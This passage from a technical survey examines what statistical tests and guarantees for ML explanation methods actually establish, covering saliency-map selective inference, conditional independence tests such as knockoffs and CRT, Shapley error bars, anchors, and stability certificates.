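As a simplified example, suppose a program highlights a region of a scan whenever its average brightness differs from that of a healthy scan by more than two standard deviations. For a highlighted region with a difference of 2.2, an ordinary two-sided test gives a p-value of 0.028, which looks significant. But every highlighted region has a difference of more than 2, and random noise exceeds 2 in 4.55% of cases and 2.2 in 2.78%. The selective p-value is therefore 2.78/4.55 = 0.61, so a difference of 2.2 is unremarkable for a highlighted region. A difference of 3.5 would still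 be significant, with a selective p-value of about 0.01.

It is much harder to find which data would have led to the same highlighted region when the model is a neural network. Miwa and colleagues make the problem manageable by varying the images along a single line, which changes only the quantity they are testing. Many common networks are piecewise linear along such a line, so an algorithm can go from piece to piece and record where the highlighted region stays the same.

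On images of pure noise, where any significant region is a false positive, the selective test kept the false positive rate to the 5% level and the ordinary test did not. A Bonferroni correction was also valid, but it had the lowest power because it has to allow for all $2^n$ regions that the map could have highlighted in an image with $n$ pixels. In one brain scan without a tumour, the ordinary p-value for the highlighted region was 0.00 and the selective one was 0.43. In a scan with a tumour, both were 0.00.

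The null hypothesis for these p-values is that the average signal in the highlighted region is the same as in the corresponding region of a healthy reference scan. The test assumes that the noise in both scans is normal with a known variance. Rejecting the null hypothesis means that this part of the image is unusual, but it is easily mistaken for evidence that the classifier used that part. If the saliency map highlighted regions that the classifier ignores, the test would still be valid, and it would still give a small p-value whenever such a region contained a tumour.

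Another version, in *Bounded P-values in Parametric Programming-based Selective Inference* (2023), compares the average inside the highlighted region with the average outside it, so it also tests the image. Later papers, including *Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (2024) and *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (2025), extend the approach to other kinds of network. A test of the image may be right for a doctor deciding whether a highlighted area is worth a second look, but an auditor who wants to know what the classifier relied on still has to replace the region and run the classifier again.

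## Testing whether a feature matters in the data

Scientists often train a model to learn about the world rather than about the model itself. A geneticist who predicts a disease from thousands of genetic markers, for example, wants to know which markers are related to the disease. The usual null hypothesis for feature $j$ is conditional independence, $X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$, which means that the feature adds no information about the outcome beyond what the other features provide.

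Candès, Fan and colleagues (2016), in *Panning for Gold*, give two reasons for preferring this to a test of each feature on its own. Markers close together on a chromosome are correlated, so a test of plain association reports a relevant marker's neighbours along with it. Such a test can also miss relevant features. If a light is on whenever exactly one of two switches is up, and each switch is up half the time, neither switch alone helps to predict the light, but the two together determine it. (A suppressor variable still counts as relevant under the conditional hypothesis.)

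### Permutation importance

The most popular way to rank features is permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests. In symbols, the importance of feature $j$ is the total increase in the model's loss after shuffling that feature:

$$VI_j=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(y_i, f(x_i^{\pi,j})\big)-L\big(y_i,f(x_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $L$ is the loss, such as the squared error, and $x_i^{\pi,j}$ is case $i$ with a shuffled value of feature $j$.

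Shuffling a feature breaks its link to the outcome, but also its links to the other features. Hooker and Mentch argue in *Please Stop Permuting Features* (2019) that this makes the results misleading, because the model has to extrapolate to cases unlike any in its training data, such as the pregnant men mentioned earlier.

An irrelevant feature can appear important. Suppose the outcome equals $x_1$, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and $x_2$ almost always has the same value as $x_1$. A decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no tests on the features, can do almost equally well by testing either one. A random forest averages many trees. If half of them test $x_1$ and half test $x_2$, its predictions are nearly perfect. But shuffling $x_2$ changes its value in half the cases, and in those the forest predicts 0.5 instead of 0 or 1. The average squared error rises by ½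 × 0.25 = 0.125, the same increase as from shuffling $x_1$. This correctly shows that the forest uses $x_2$, but concluding that $x_2$ matters in the data would be a false positive.

Hooker and Mentch found the same effect in simulations with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. Random forests and neural networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with equally large effects, and often above a feature with a larger effect. A linear model trained on the same data ranked the features correctly, because linear models extrapolate well when the true relationship is linear.

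Hooker and Mentch recommend either drawing a feature's new values from its distribution given the other features, or retraining the model without the feature. In a linear model, both methods reduce the importance of a feature that the others can predict. If two features have a correlation of 0.9, only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of the variation in each is not explained by the other, and its importance falls to 19% of what it would be without the correlation. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature ranked high when they shuffled it and low when they retrained the model after shuffling.

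Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) make the same criticism in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* and propose replacements that account for the correlations. But a better score still doesn't come with an error rate, and any test has limits here.

### No test works for every distribution

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, proved that conditional independence is untestable without further assumptions. Let $Z$ stand for the other features, at least one of which is continuous. If a test of $X \perp Y \mid Z$ produces false positives at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution that satisfies the null hypothesis, it also detects every real effect at most 5% of the time. In symbols, for a test at level $\alpha$ on a sample of any size,

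$$\sup_{P \in H_0} P(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \;\;\Longrightarrow\;\; Q(\text{reject}) \le \alpha \;\text{ for every } Q \notin H_0$$

An analyst who ignored the data and rejected at random 5% of the time would do just as well.

The proof works by hiding one variable in the digits of another. Suppose the bank wants to know whether an applicant's debt helps to predict default once it knows the applicant's income. If someone earns £30,412.57 and spends 47% of it on debt, we can append the 47 to the income to get £30,412.5747, a change of less than a penny. After we do this for everyone, the data are almost unchanged, but we can read each person's debt from their income. Debt then adds no information beyond income, so the null hypothesis is true. A valid test can report that debt matters at most 5% of the time in the altered data, and if it can't tell the two data sets apart, the same limit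 applies to the original data. A test that examined the fourth decimal place could tell them apart, but for any particular test, we can hide the debt in later digits that it doesn't detect.

This problem does not arise if $Z$ has only a few possible values, because the analyst can test for an association separately at each value. It also does not arise for the simpler hypothesis $X \perp Y$, because shuffling gives a valid test whatever the distribution.

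We have to assume that people's incomes don't encode their debts, even though nobody believes they do. Classical statistics assumes something about how the outcome depends on the features, for example that it follows a logistic regression. Even when that assumption is correct, the p-values can be wrong. Candès and colleagues simulated data sets of 500 people with 200 features, for which logistic regression was the correct model. A feature with no effect had a standard p-value below 0.05 in 17% to 19% of the data sets, because the usual formula is only reliable when there are far more people than features.

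### Assuming that the features' distribution is known

Candès and colleagues reverse the classical approach by assuming nothing about how the outcome depends on the features, but treating the joint distribution of the features as known. Treating it as known is reasonable when experimenters set the features themselves, or when they have plenty of extra data without outcomes. In genetics, for example, researchers know much more about how markers vary together than about how they cause disease.

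Their **conditional randomization test** (CRT) resembles the Interpretability Randomization Test, but it replaces a feature's values for everyone in the data set and compares them with the real outcomes:

1. Calculate a statistic $T$ for the feature's apparent importance, such as the size of its coefficient in a regression on all the features.
2. Replace the feature's whole column with values drawn from its distribution given the other features, without looking at the outcomes. Refit the regression and record the new statistic. Do this $K$ times.
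3. Calculate the p-value as in that test, from the number of new statistics that are at least as large as $T$.

If the null hypothesis is true, the outcomes contain no information about the feature beyond what the other features provide. The real column is then one more draw, so the false positive rate for each feature is at most the chosen level, for any sample size. This holds even if the regression describes the data poorly, although a poor regression reduces power. To control the false discovery rate (FDR) over many features, users typically apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the p-values, with the same caveat about dependence as before.

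**Model-X knockoffs** avoid p-values and need only one fit. The analyst creates a fake copy $\tilde X_j$ of every feature, again without looking at the outcomes. The copies must be such that swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the columns unchanged. The analyst then fits one model to the real and fake features together and calculates, for example,

$$W_j = |\hat b_j| - |\hat b_{\tilde j}|$$

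where $\hat b_j$ and $\hat b_{\tilde j}$ are the coefficients of the feature and its copy. The features with the largest $W_j$ make the list, with the same cut-off rule as in the One-Shot Feature Test.

That test had to assume that its differences were independent. With knockoffs, the swapping condition guarantees the property the rule requires: given the sizes of the $W_j$, the signs for irrelevant features are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. This holds however correlated the features are. The procedure therefore keeps the FDR at or below the target for any sample size and any relationship between features and outcome.

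The test loses power when features are strongly correlated, because each copy must then closely resemble its original, which makes it harder to detect that the original matters more. If two normally distributed features have a correlation of 0.5, each copy can be uncorrelated with its original. If their correlation is 0.9, the correlation between copy and original must be at least 0.8 on average over the two features.

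Candès and colleagues applied knockoffs to 377,749 genetic markers from 1,917 people with Crohn's disease and 2,996 without. The method made twice as many discoveries as the original analysis. Neighbouring markers can be nearly identical, so the researchers grouped them and tested one representative per group. A discovery therefore refers to a stretch of the genome rather than a single marker. Because they also had to estimate the markers' distribution, the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

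**Conditional predictive impact** (CPI) corrects permutation importance by replacing a feature with its knockoff instead of shuffling it, then measuring the change in a trained model's loss (Watson and Wright, 2019, *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms*). The null hypothesis is that the average loss does not increase, which must be true if the feature is conditionally independent of the outcome. A one-sided t-test on the changes in loss for new cases gives a p-value. CPI works with any model and any loss function, but it needs a valid way of generating knockoffs, and its false positive rate is only guaranteed to approach the chosen level as the number of cases grows.

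### When the assumed distribution is wrong

Suppose all variables are normal with mean 0 and variance 1. $X_1$ has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and $X_2$ has a correlation of 0.6 with $X_1$ but adds no information about the outcome beyond $X_1$. An analyst tests $X_2$ with the CRT at the 0.05 level, using the average product of $X_2$ and the outcome as the statistic. If the analyst wrongly believes that the correlation between $X_1$ and $X_2$ is 0.5, the replacements will be slightly too weakly related to the outcome. The test then falsely reports $X_2$ about one time in eight with 100 people, instead of one in 20, more than half the time with 1,000 people, and almost always with 10,000. If the analyst ignored the correlation and shuffled $X_2$, the test would give a false positive more than 90% of the time with only 100 people.

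More data therefore makes a fixed error in the distribution more harmful, although it usually also allows a better estimate. In simulations by Candès and colleagues, the FDR stayed below its 10% target even when the estimated covariances were almost 100% off, and the procedure lost only about 20% of its power. But they had pushed the estimates towards the correlations in the sample, which makes the copies too similar to the originals and tends to make the procedure too cautious. A user who underestimates the correlations, as in the example above, can't count on the same protection. Candès and colleagues also varied the estimates for real genetic data in both directions, and again found no significant violation of the target.

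### Estimating predictions instead

An analyst who can't model the features' distribution may still be able to predict well. Shah and Peters suggest predicting the feature $X$ and the outcome $Y$ from the other features $Z$, then multiplying the two prediction errors for each person. Under the null hypothesis, the average product should be close to zero. Their **generalised covariance measure** (GCM) is this average divided by its standard error, which the analyst compares with a normal distribution.

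The false positive rate approaches the chosen level if the mean squared errors of the two estimated regressions, multiplied together, shrink faster than $1/n$. These errors measure how far the estimates are from the best possible predictions, excluding unavoidable noise. The requirement is fairly weak because one good regression can compensate for a mediocre one. But suppose both are off by 0.1 in the same direction for the same people, and the noise in the product has a standard deviation of 1. The average product is then 0.01 instead of zero. With 10,000 people, the standard error is also 0.01, so a two-sided test at the 0.05 level gives a false positive about 17% of the time. With 100,000 people, the rate is nearly 90%.

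The GCM can also miss a feature that matters. If an outcome is more likely when blood pressure is unusually high or unusually low, the positive and negative products can cancel, and the test will have little power however large the sample is.

**Leave-one-covariate-out** (LOCO) inference trains one model with the feature and another without it, then compares their losses on new cases. The null hypothesis is that the best possible prediction without the feature is as accurate as the best possible prediction with it. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) explains why an ordinary t-test on the differences in loss fails. If the feature is irrelevant, the two models become almost identical as the sample grows, so the differences and their variation both shrink towards zero. The test then divides one tiny number by another, and the result may not follow a bell curve.

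One solution is to train and evaluate the two models on separate data, which keeps the variation from vanishing but greatly reduces power. Another is to increase the estimated variance artificially. Both control the false positive rate only in large samples. *Conditional Feature Importance revisited* (2025) notes that LOCO can also fail to control false positives when features are highly correlated.

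Retraining a model for every feature is slow, so some researchers instead predict each feature from the others, shuffle the prediction errors among the cases, and add them back to the predictions. This gives realistic replacement values if the errors have the same distribution for every case. In *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations* (2023), a test with ordinary shuffling failed to control the false positive rate on correlated data, while the version with shuffled errors controlled it. This method shares the name CPI with another method. According to *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, it needs a variance correction for the same reason as LOCO.

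### Population Shapley values

All the tests so far give two nearly identical features little or no credit, because neither adds much to the other, whereas Shapley values split the credit between them. Williamson and Feng (2020) developed inference for a population version of Shapley values. They define $v(S)$ as the accuracy of the best possible prediction from the features in $S$, and a feature's score is the usual Shapley average of the accuracy it adds to each set. The analyst estimates $v(S)$ by training models on many sets of features, and can then calculate confidence intervals and p-values. These are valid in large samples if the models approach the best predictions fast enough.

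The null hypothesis is that the feature adds no accuracy to any set of other features. This is much stronger than conditional independence, so rejecting it establishes less. Suppose income alone explains 30% of the variation in an outcome, and a postcode index has a correlation of 0.9 with income but adds nothing once income is known. In a linear setting, the index alone explains 0.81 × 30% = 24.3%. Its Shapley value is the average of 24.3% and 0, or about 12%, so it will be significant in a large enough study. *Measuring Variable Importance in Heterogeneous Treatment Effects with Confidence* (2024) describes this as smearing importance over correlated variables. That may suit someone who wants a cheap substitute for income data, but a geneticist looking for the relevant marker would count it as a false positive.

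### Comparing the tests on correlated features

| Method | Null hypothesis | Known or estimated | Error controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRT | $X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$ | Distribution of $X_j$ given the other features | False positive rate per feature, any sample size |
| Model-X knockoffs | $X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$ | Joint distribution of all features | FDR, any sample size |
| CPI | Replacing $X_j$ with its knockoff doesn't raise the model's average loss | Joint distribution of all features | False positive rate per feature, large samples |
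| GCM | $X_j \perp Y \mid X_{-j}$ | Predictions of $X_j$ and $Y$ from the other features | False positive rate per feature, large samples |
| LOCO | The best prediction is as accurate without $X_j$ | Best predictions with and without $X_j$ | False positive rate per feature, large samples, with a corrected variance |
| Population Shapley | $X_j$ adds no accuracy to any set of features | Best predictions from many sets of features | False positive rate per feature, large samples |

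Correlation between features reduces the power of any test of conditional independence. An ordinary regression test that detects an effect 80% of the time when two features are uncorrelated detects it 68% of the time if their correlation is 0.5, 39% if it is 0.8, and 23% if it is 0.9.

Candès and colleagues compared the CRT and knockoffs on simulated data with 400 people and 600 features, where neighbouring features had a correlation of 0.3. Forty features affected a yes-or-no outcome, and the target FDR was 10%. The two methods controlled the FDR about equally well, and the CRT had somewhat higher power. But the CRT took about three years of computing time, even with shortcuts, while knockoffs took six hours. In larger simulations, Candès and colleagues also applied Benjamini–Hochberg to tests of plain association, and the FDR quickly rose above the target as the correlations increased.

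The advantage can reverse when correlations are stronger. *The leave-one-covariate-out conditional randomization test* (2020) compares knockoffs with a faster variant of the CRT at correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, also with a target FDR of 10%. The variant had at least as much power as knockoffs at 0.2 but less at 0.5 and 0.8. However, knockoffs often produced a substantially different list of features when the random copies were redrawn. The FDR guarantee is an average over these lists, so it no longer holds if a researcher generates several and publishes the most interesting one.

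### Significance tests for global SHAP scores

Many researchers with a SHAP ranking would like to add p-values to it. *φ-Table* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to do this for models that predict a number. It averages each feature's absolute SHAP values over a sample of cases, selects the features with the highest averages, and fits a linear regression of the model's output on those features. The table lists each selected feature's SHAP importance next to its regression coefficient, along with the coefficient's standard error, confidence interval and p-value. It also reports how well the regression fits the model and how much the coefficients change when the cases are resampled.

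The null hypothesis is that a feature's coefficient is zero in the best linear approximation to $f(X)$, given the other selected features. This is a claim about the model, because the regression doesn't use the real outcome $Y$. If the model has learned a spurious pattern, that pattern can have a tiny p-value in the table. Running the model on more cases will make the p-value smaller but add no evidence about the outcome.

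It is also a narrow claim about the model. If the output depends on the square of a feature symmetric around zero, the feature can have a high SHAP importance and a coefficient of exactly zero. A large p-value therefore means only that the feature has no clear upward or downward trend. Kim and colleagues make this point, and it is the main reason they report importance and direction separately.

Kim and colleagues tested the table on simulated data in which some features had no overall direction by construction, and it wrongly gave these features a direction about 7% of the time. They also checked the confidence intervals on seven real data sets with simulated outcomes. The intervals contained the reference coefficient at least 97% of the time on six data sets, but only 75% of the time on the seventh, the Californian housing data. The reference was the coefficient for the same selected features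 in the full data set, so this check didn't cover errors from choosing the features. They say that the p-values are nominal and not adjusted for the selection.

A test of SHAP values can assess whether a feature matters in the data if it includes the real outcomes. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) calculates Shapley values for people who were not in the model's training data, and tests whether a gene's Shapley values are related to those people's actual outcomes after accounting for the other genes' Shapley values. The p-values are conditional on the trained model and don't reflect the uncertainty from training it. Training the model again on other patients could change the Shapley values and which genes are significant.

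## What error bars, precision bounds and stability certificates guarantee

The tests in the last two sections limit how often a method reports an effect that isn't there. Many explanation methods come with other guarantees, such as an interval around each score or a certificate that the explanation is stable. To judge such a guarantee, a user needs to know what is random, which event has a bounded probability, and which errors the bound leaves out.

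### Error bars on Shapley values

Software usually estimates Shapley values from a random sample of feature sets, so two runs on the same case give different scores. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, describe the simplest estimator. It draws $n$ random sets $S_1, \dots, S_n$ of the other features, with the probabilities that the Shapley formula gives them, and averages the change from revealing feature $j$:

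$$\hat\phi_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[v(S_i\cup\{j\})-v(S_i)\big]$$

If the individual changes have standard deviation $s$, the average has a standard error of $s/\sqrt{n}$. In large samples, an interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate contains the exact Shapley value about 95% of the time.

The postcode example shows what this interval covers. The refused applicant's postcode, which the loan model ignores, had a conditional Shapley value of +1. Revealing the postcode raises the expected risk by 2 points if the random set leaves out income, and changes nothing if the set includes it. Each happens half the time, so the changes have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, and the standard error is $1/\sqrt{n}$:

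| Sampled sets | Standard error | Typical 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.2 | 0.61 to 1.39 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| 2,500 | 0.02 | 0.96 to 1.04 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.98 to 1.02 |

As the sample grows, the interval converges to 1. But for an auditor who wants to know whether the model uses postcodes, the right answer is 0. Every interval in the table excludes 0, so more sampling makes the auditor more confident of the wrong answer.

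A bootstrap interval, computed by resampling the recorded changes, also covers only the uncertainty from the random choice of sets. With 100 changes, it is about as wide as the interval in the table. To include the uncertainty from training, the analyst would also have to resample the training data and refit the model.

### BayesLIME and BayesSHAP

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, add intervals to LIME and Kernel SHAP. They treat the model's output for each altered case $z$ as a linear function plus random error:

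$$f(z)=\phi^\top z+\varepsilon,\qquad \varepsilon\sim N\!\left(0,\frac{\sigma^2}{\pi_x(z)}\right)$$

The coefficients $\phi$ are the explanation, and $\pi_x(z)$ is the weight that LIME or SHAP gives to the altered case $z$. With a vague prior for $\phi$ and $\sigma^2$, Bayes' rule yields a 95% credible interval for each coefficient, a range that contains the coefficient with 95% probability if the assumptions hold.

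As the number of altered cases grows, the intervals shrink toward zero width, but the error term settles at the size of the mismatch between the line and the model. For the earlier function $x^3-x$ and a window of half-width 1.29, the interval for the slope would narrow around zero, while the error would keep a standard deviation of about 0.33. A user who checks both the interval and the error can see that a line describes this model badly.

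The intervals also help users to decide how often to run the model. After $S$ runs, the number of further runs needed for a margin of $W$ on either side of each coefficient is about

$$G=\frac{4s^2}{\bar\pi\,(W/1.96)^2}-S$$

where $s^2$ is the weighted average squared error so far and $\bar\pi$ the average weight. With $s^2 = 0.01$, $\bar\pi = 0.5$ and 200 runs done, a margin of 0.02 takes about 570 more runs and a margin of 0.01 about 2,870.

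Slack and colleagues tested the intervals by calculating them from 100 altered cases and counting how many contained the true score. They did this for 13 groups of cases, including criminal justice records, loan applications, photographs and handwritten digits. The 95% intervals contained the true score 91.4% to 97.2% of the time for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. BayesSHAP did worst on the criminal justice records, where its intervals missed the true score 12.1% of the time, more than twice the expected 5%.

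But the "true" score was the one the same method gave with 10,000 altered cases. The experiment therefore shows that the intervals account fairly well for sampling noise, but it couldn't have detected whether the method credited the wrong feature. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that their methods may describe a highly non-linear model poorly, and expect them to be vulnerable to the attack that hid a classifier's racism from LIME and SHAP.

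### Whether the top features keep their rank

Since most users look only at the top few features, Goldwasser and Hooker test whether the observed order would survive unlimited sampling. If the runner-up is the leader's closest rival, their test at the 0.05 level confirms the leader when

$$\frac{\hat\phi_1-\hat\phi_2}{\sqrt{s_1^2/n_1+s_2^2/n_2}}>1.96$$

A one-sided test would normally use a cut-off of 1.645. But the analyst picks the leader after seeing the scores, and if two features are really tied, either can come out ahead by chance. The lower cut-off would then falsely confirm a leader 10% of the time.

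Once the top-ranked feature passes its test, the procedure tests the second feature against those below it, and so on until a test fails. The probability that all the confirmed ranks are correct is at least 95% if the scores are independent, unbiased and normally distributed with known variances. If the individual changes for two features each have a standard deviation of 1, confirming a gap of 0.2 between their scores takes about 190 sampled sets per feature, and a gap of 0.1 takes about 770. Income and the postcode both have a conditional value of exactly 1, so no amount of sampling can establish an order between them.

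Goldwasser and Hooker offer two versions of their method for users who want to keep sampling until the test passes. One uses a stricter test that accounts for repeated testing. The other discards the samples for a pair of features after each failed comparison and draws new ones. The version with the stricter test often used up its sampling budget before confirming the order of the top five features.

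The basic procedure was tried on neural networks for five data sets, with 30 cases from each and 50 runs per case. A second test checked whether the top five features were the right set, regardless of order. The two tests, five data sets, two ways of estimating Shapley values and three error levels gave 60 combinations. In all of them, even the worst case had an error rate no higher than the chosen level. On German credit data with 20 features, the test at the 0.05 level couldn't confirm even the top feature in more than a quarter of the cases. An ordinary SHAP chart would have put one feature first every time without any warning.

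An error in this experiment meant disagreeing with the most common ranking over the 50 runs. Postcode could rank high in all 50 even if the model ignored it, and the test would then confirm its rank without making an error by this definition.

### Rules with a precision bound

Anchors replace scores with a rule. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define an anchor as a set of conditions that the case satisfies and that nearly always leads to the same prediction. For a model of loans on the Lending Club website, one anchor was that a credit score of 649 or lower leads to the prediction "bad loan". The precision of a rule $A$ is the share of altered cases $z$ satisfying the rule that get the same prediction as the original case $x$, and the method aims for

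$$P\big(\text{prec}(A)\ge\tau\big)\ge 1-\delta,\qquad \text{prec}(A)=P\big(f(z)=f(x)\mid A\big)$$

With $\tau = 0.95$, at least 95% of the altered cases covered by the rule must get the same prediction. The method can only estimate this share from a sample, so it may accept a rule that falls short, and $\delta$ limits the probability of that error.

Precision is an average, so a rule can meet a precision bound and still be wrong for most people in some groups. Suppose incomes and years in the job follow independent bell curves with standard deviations of 10 and 2. The rule "spends 50% of income on debt, so the bank refuses" then has 96% precision for the loan model. Among applicants who match the rule but earn 70, the bank refuses only 31%.

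*Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (2022) equates precision with what it calls local sufficiency. A sufficient rule can leave out features that the model uses, as this one does with income and years in the job. It can also include features that the model ignores. Adding "and the phone number ends in 7" leaves the precision at 96%, and if a bank refused 96% of all applicants, that condition would meet the precision bound by itself. Adding such conditions reduces a rule's coverage, the share of cases it applies to, and anchors are supposed to have the highest coverage possible. But *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) notes that the default software looks for short rules instead, because calculating coverage can take a lot of computation.

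*Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024) compares anchors with its own rules, which have no minimum precision. Every anchor exceeded the precision threshold of 0.95, while the new rules mostly had a precision of 0.8 to 0.9 for models that combine many decision trees. The anchors' higher precision came with lower coverage. For LightGBM, the most complex type of model in the comparison, they applied to fewer cases than the new rules on every data set where the researchers could run both.

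The bound also depends on how the method alters the input. For images, Ribeiro and colleagues keep the segments named in the rule and lay another photograph over the rest, which they admit is "quite unrealistic". A precision of 95% on these composites doesn't imply 95% on ordinary photographs. *GANchors* (2019) argues that the composites don't represent the distribution the model was trained for, and uses a generative model to make better images.

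For text, *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models* (2021) offers a stricter guarantee that no permitted change to the words outside the explanation alters the prediction. Its method can also make a LIME explanation or an anchor robust in this sense by adding the fewest extra words needed.

### Certificates of stability

A similar idea for images is to show the model only the parts that an explanation selects and check whether the prediction stays the same when other parts are added back. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (Xue, Alur and Wong, 2023) gives an example in which the model labels an image "goldfish" when it sees only the quarter that SHAP ranks highest. Adding one more patch changes the label to "axolotl".

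An explanation is stable if adding more features to those it selects never changes the prediction. With $n$ features, of which the explanation selects $k$, there are $2^{n-k}$ possible additions, too many to check. Multiplicative smoothing avoids this check by changing the model. It makes many copies of the input, keeps each feature in a share $\lambda$ of the copies, blanks it in the others, and averages the model's predictions on them.

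Adding one feature can affect only the copies that keep it, so it changes the average probability of any class by at most $\lambda$. Adding $r$ features can lower the leading class by at most $r\lambda$ and raise its nearest rival by as much. The prediction therefore survives any addition of up to

$$r=\frac{p_1-p_2}{2\lambda}$$

features, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the smoothed probabilities of the top two classes when the model sees only the selected features. If these are 0.7 and 0.1 and $\lambda$ is 1/8, the radius is 2.4, so the certificate covers two extra features. Since $p_1-p_2$ can't exceed 1, a $\lambda$ above 1/2 never certifies even one.

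This certificate is deterministic because Xue and colleagues choose the masks so that a small number of copies, usually 64, gives the exact average. However, it applies only to the smoothed model, which tends to be less accurate than the original. It is also conservative. With the image divided into 64 patches and $\lambda = 1/8$, it can never cover more than four extra patches, but when the researchers searched 250 images for additions that would change the prediction, the explanations often held until up to half the image had been restored.

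Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, dispense with smoothing and estimate how often the prediction survives. Their stability rate is the probability that it stays the same after a random addition of up to $r$ features, with every possible addition equally likely. To estimate this rate to within $\varepsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$, it is enough to try

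$$N\ge\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

random additions. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.05, that is 738. If the prediction survives every addition tried, 59 are enough to conclude, with 95% confidence, that at most 5% of additions would change it.

The latter theorem is weaker than Jin and colleagues' description of it. They say it certifies "hard" stability, which means that no addition changes the prediction. In their experiments an image has 196 patches and the explanation selects 49, leaving 147 that could be added. Suppose adding one of these always flips the prediction. At a radius of two patches there are 10,879 possible additions, and only 147 of them, or 1.4%, include that patch. All 59 random trials would miss it about 45% of the time, and the user would then have a valid certificate even though adding that single patch changes the prediction.

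On 2,000 photographs, the sampling method gave useful guarantees at radii where multiplicative smoothing gave none. With $\lambda = 0.25$, smoothing's guarantee covers adding at most two of an image's 196 patches, whereas Jin and colleagues compared explanations after adding up to 100. LIME and SHAP had the highest stability rates for the image models, and every method beat a random selection of patches. For RoBERTa, a language model, the methods were harder to tell apart.

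Stability doesn't rule out false positives. These methods blank features by setting them to zero. In the loan model, the refused applicant scores 44 with only debt and the phone digit present. Adding income, years in the job or both gives 38, 36 or 30, so the bank refuses in all four cases. "Debt and phone digit" is therefore a stable explanation, although the model ignores the digit. An explanation that selects every feature is also trivially stable. A certificate for small additions doesn't require the selected features to reproduce the original prediction, so their prediction can be stable but differ from the original.

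### Regions where an explanation stays accurate

A local explanation is more useful if the reader knows how far it applies. In *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024) look for the widest region around a case in which the explanation still predicts the model's output well. They measure this by fidelity, 1 minus the absolute difference between the explanation's prediction and the model's output, and require it to be at least 0.75 throughout the region. Their algorithm samples points in a cube around the case, enlarges the cube if all pass, and shrinks it if any fail.

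Such a region would have helped with the function $x^3-x$, for which the slope at zero changed sign with the window. But it wouldn't have settled which slope was right:

| Explanation at $x = 0$ | Widest region with fidelity of at least 0.75 |
|---|---|
| $x$ lowers the output (slope −1) | −0.63 to 0.63 |
| $x$ has no effect (slope 0) | −0.27 to 0.27 |
| $x$ raises the output (slope +1) | −0.13 to 0.13 |

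All three regions are correct. The output barely changes close to zero, so even an explanation with the wrong sign predicts it well enough. The true slope has the widest region here, which is a reason to compare widths rather than accept any explanation that has a region.

The sampled points are random, so the algorithm can miss a violation. If a fraction $p$ of the region falls below the threshold, $Q$ uniformly sampled points all miss it with probability

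$$(1-p)^Q\le e^{-Qp}$$

For $p$ = 1%, 100 points miss the violation 37% of the time and 1,000 points almost never do. If $p$ is one in 10,000, even 10,000 points miss it 37% of the time. The user doesn't know $p$. Dhurandhar and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from the fidelities of the sampled points, but sampling those same points found no violation. They also propose sampling more heavily where fidelity is lowest, which works better when there are thousands of features.

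In a simulation with ten features, the true region extended 0.1 in each direction. With ten points per step, the adaptive strategy returned an average of 0.142. A cube of that size has 33 times the correct volume. With 10,000 points per step, the strategy returned 0.1.

The researchers also certified LIME explanations for 22 cases in a credit data set with 23 features. They then computed new explanations for other people inside and outside each certified region. The top five features overlapped with those of the certified explanation by an average of 85% inside the region and 77% outside. Explanations were therefore more similar inside the region, but the difference was modest.

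For one case in the same data, LIME gave the most weight to the average age of the person's accounts and the number of satisfactory accounts, while SHAP gave the most weight to an external risk estimate. Both explanations had certified regions. LIME's region was wider, but SHAP's explanation was more accurate for the case itself.

### Guarantees and the claims people read into them

None of the claims in the last column follows from the guarantee beside it.

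| Method | What is random | Guarantee | Claim a user may read into it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard error or bootstrap interval for SHAP | Sampled feature sets | About 95% of intervals contain the method's exact score | The model uses this feature, because the interval excludes zero |
| BayesLIME and BayesSHAP | Altered cases | If the assumptions hold, the coefficient is in the interval with 95% probability | There is a 95% chance that the explanation is right |
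| Ranking test | Sampled feature sets | All confirmed ranks match the method's exact ranking with at least 95% probability | These features matter most to the model |
| Anchor | Altered cases, and the sample used to estimate precision | With high probability, at least 95% of altered cases that satisfy the rule get the same prediction | The model decided because of these conditions |
| Multiplicative smoothing | Nothing, once the masks are fixed | No addition of up to $r$ features changes the smoothed model's prediction | The original model relies on the selected features |
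| Stability rate | Sampled additions | The estimated share of harmless additions is within $\varepsilon$ of the true share with probability at least $1-\delta$ | No small addition can change the prediction |
| Certified region | Sampled points | A violation goes unnoticed with a probability that depends on its unknown size | The explanation credits the right features throughout the region |

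## Measuring false positives and power where the answer is known

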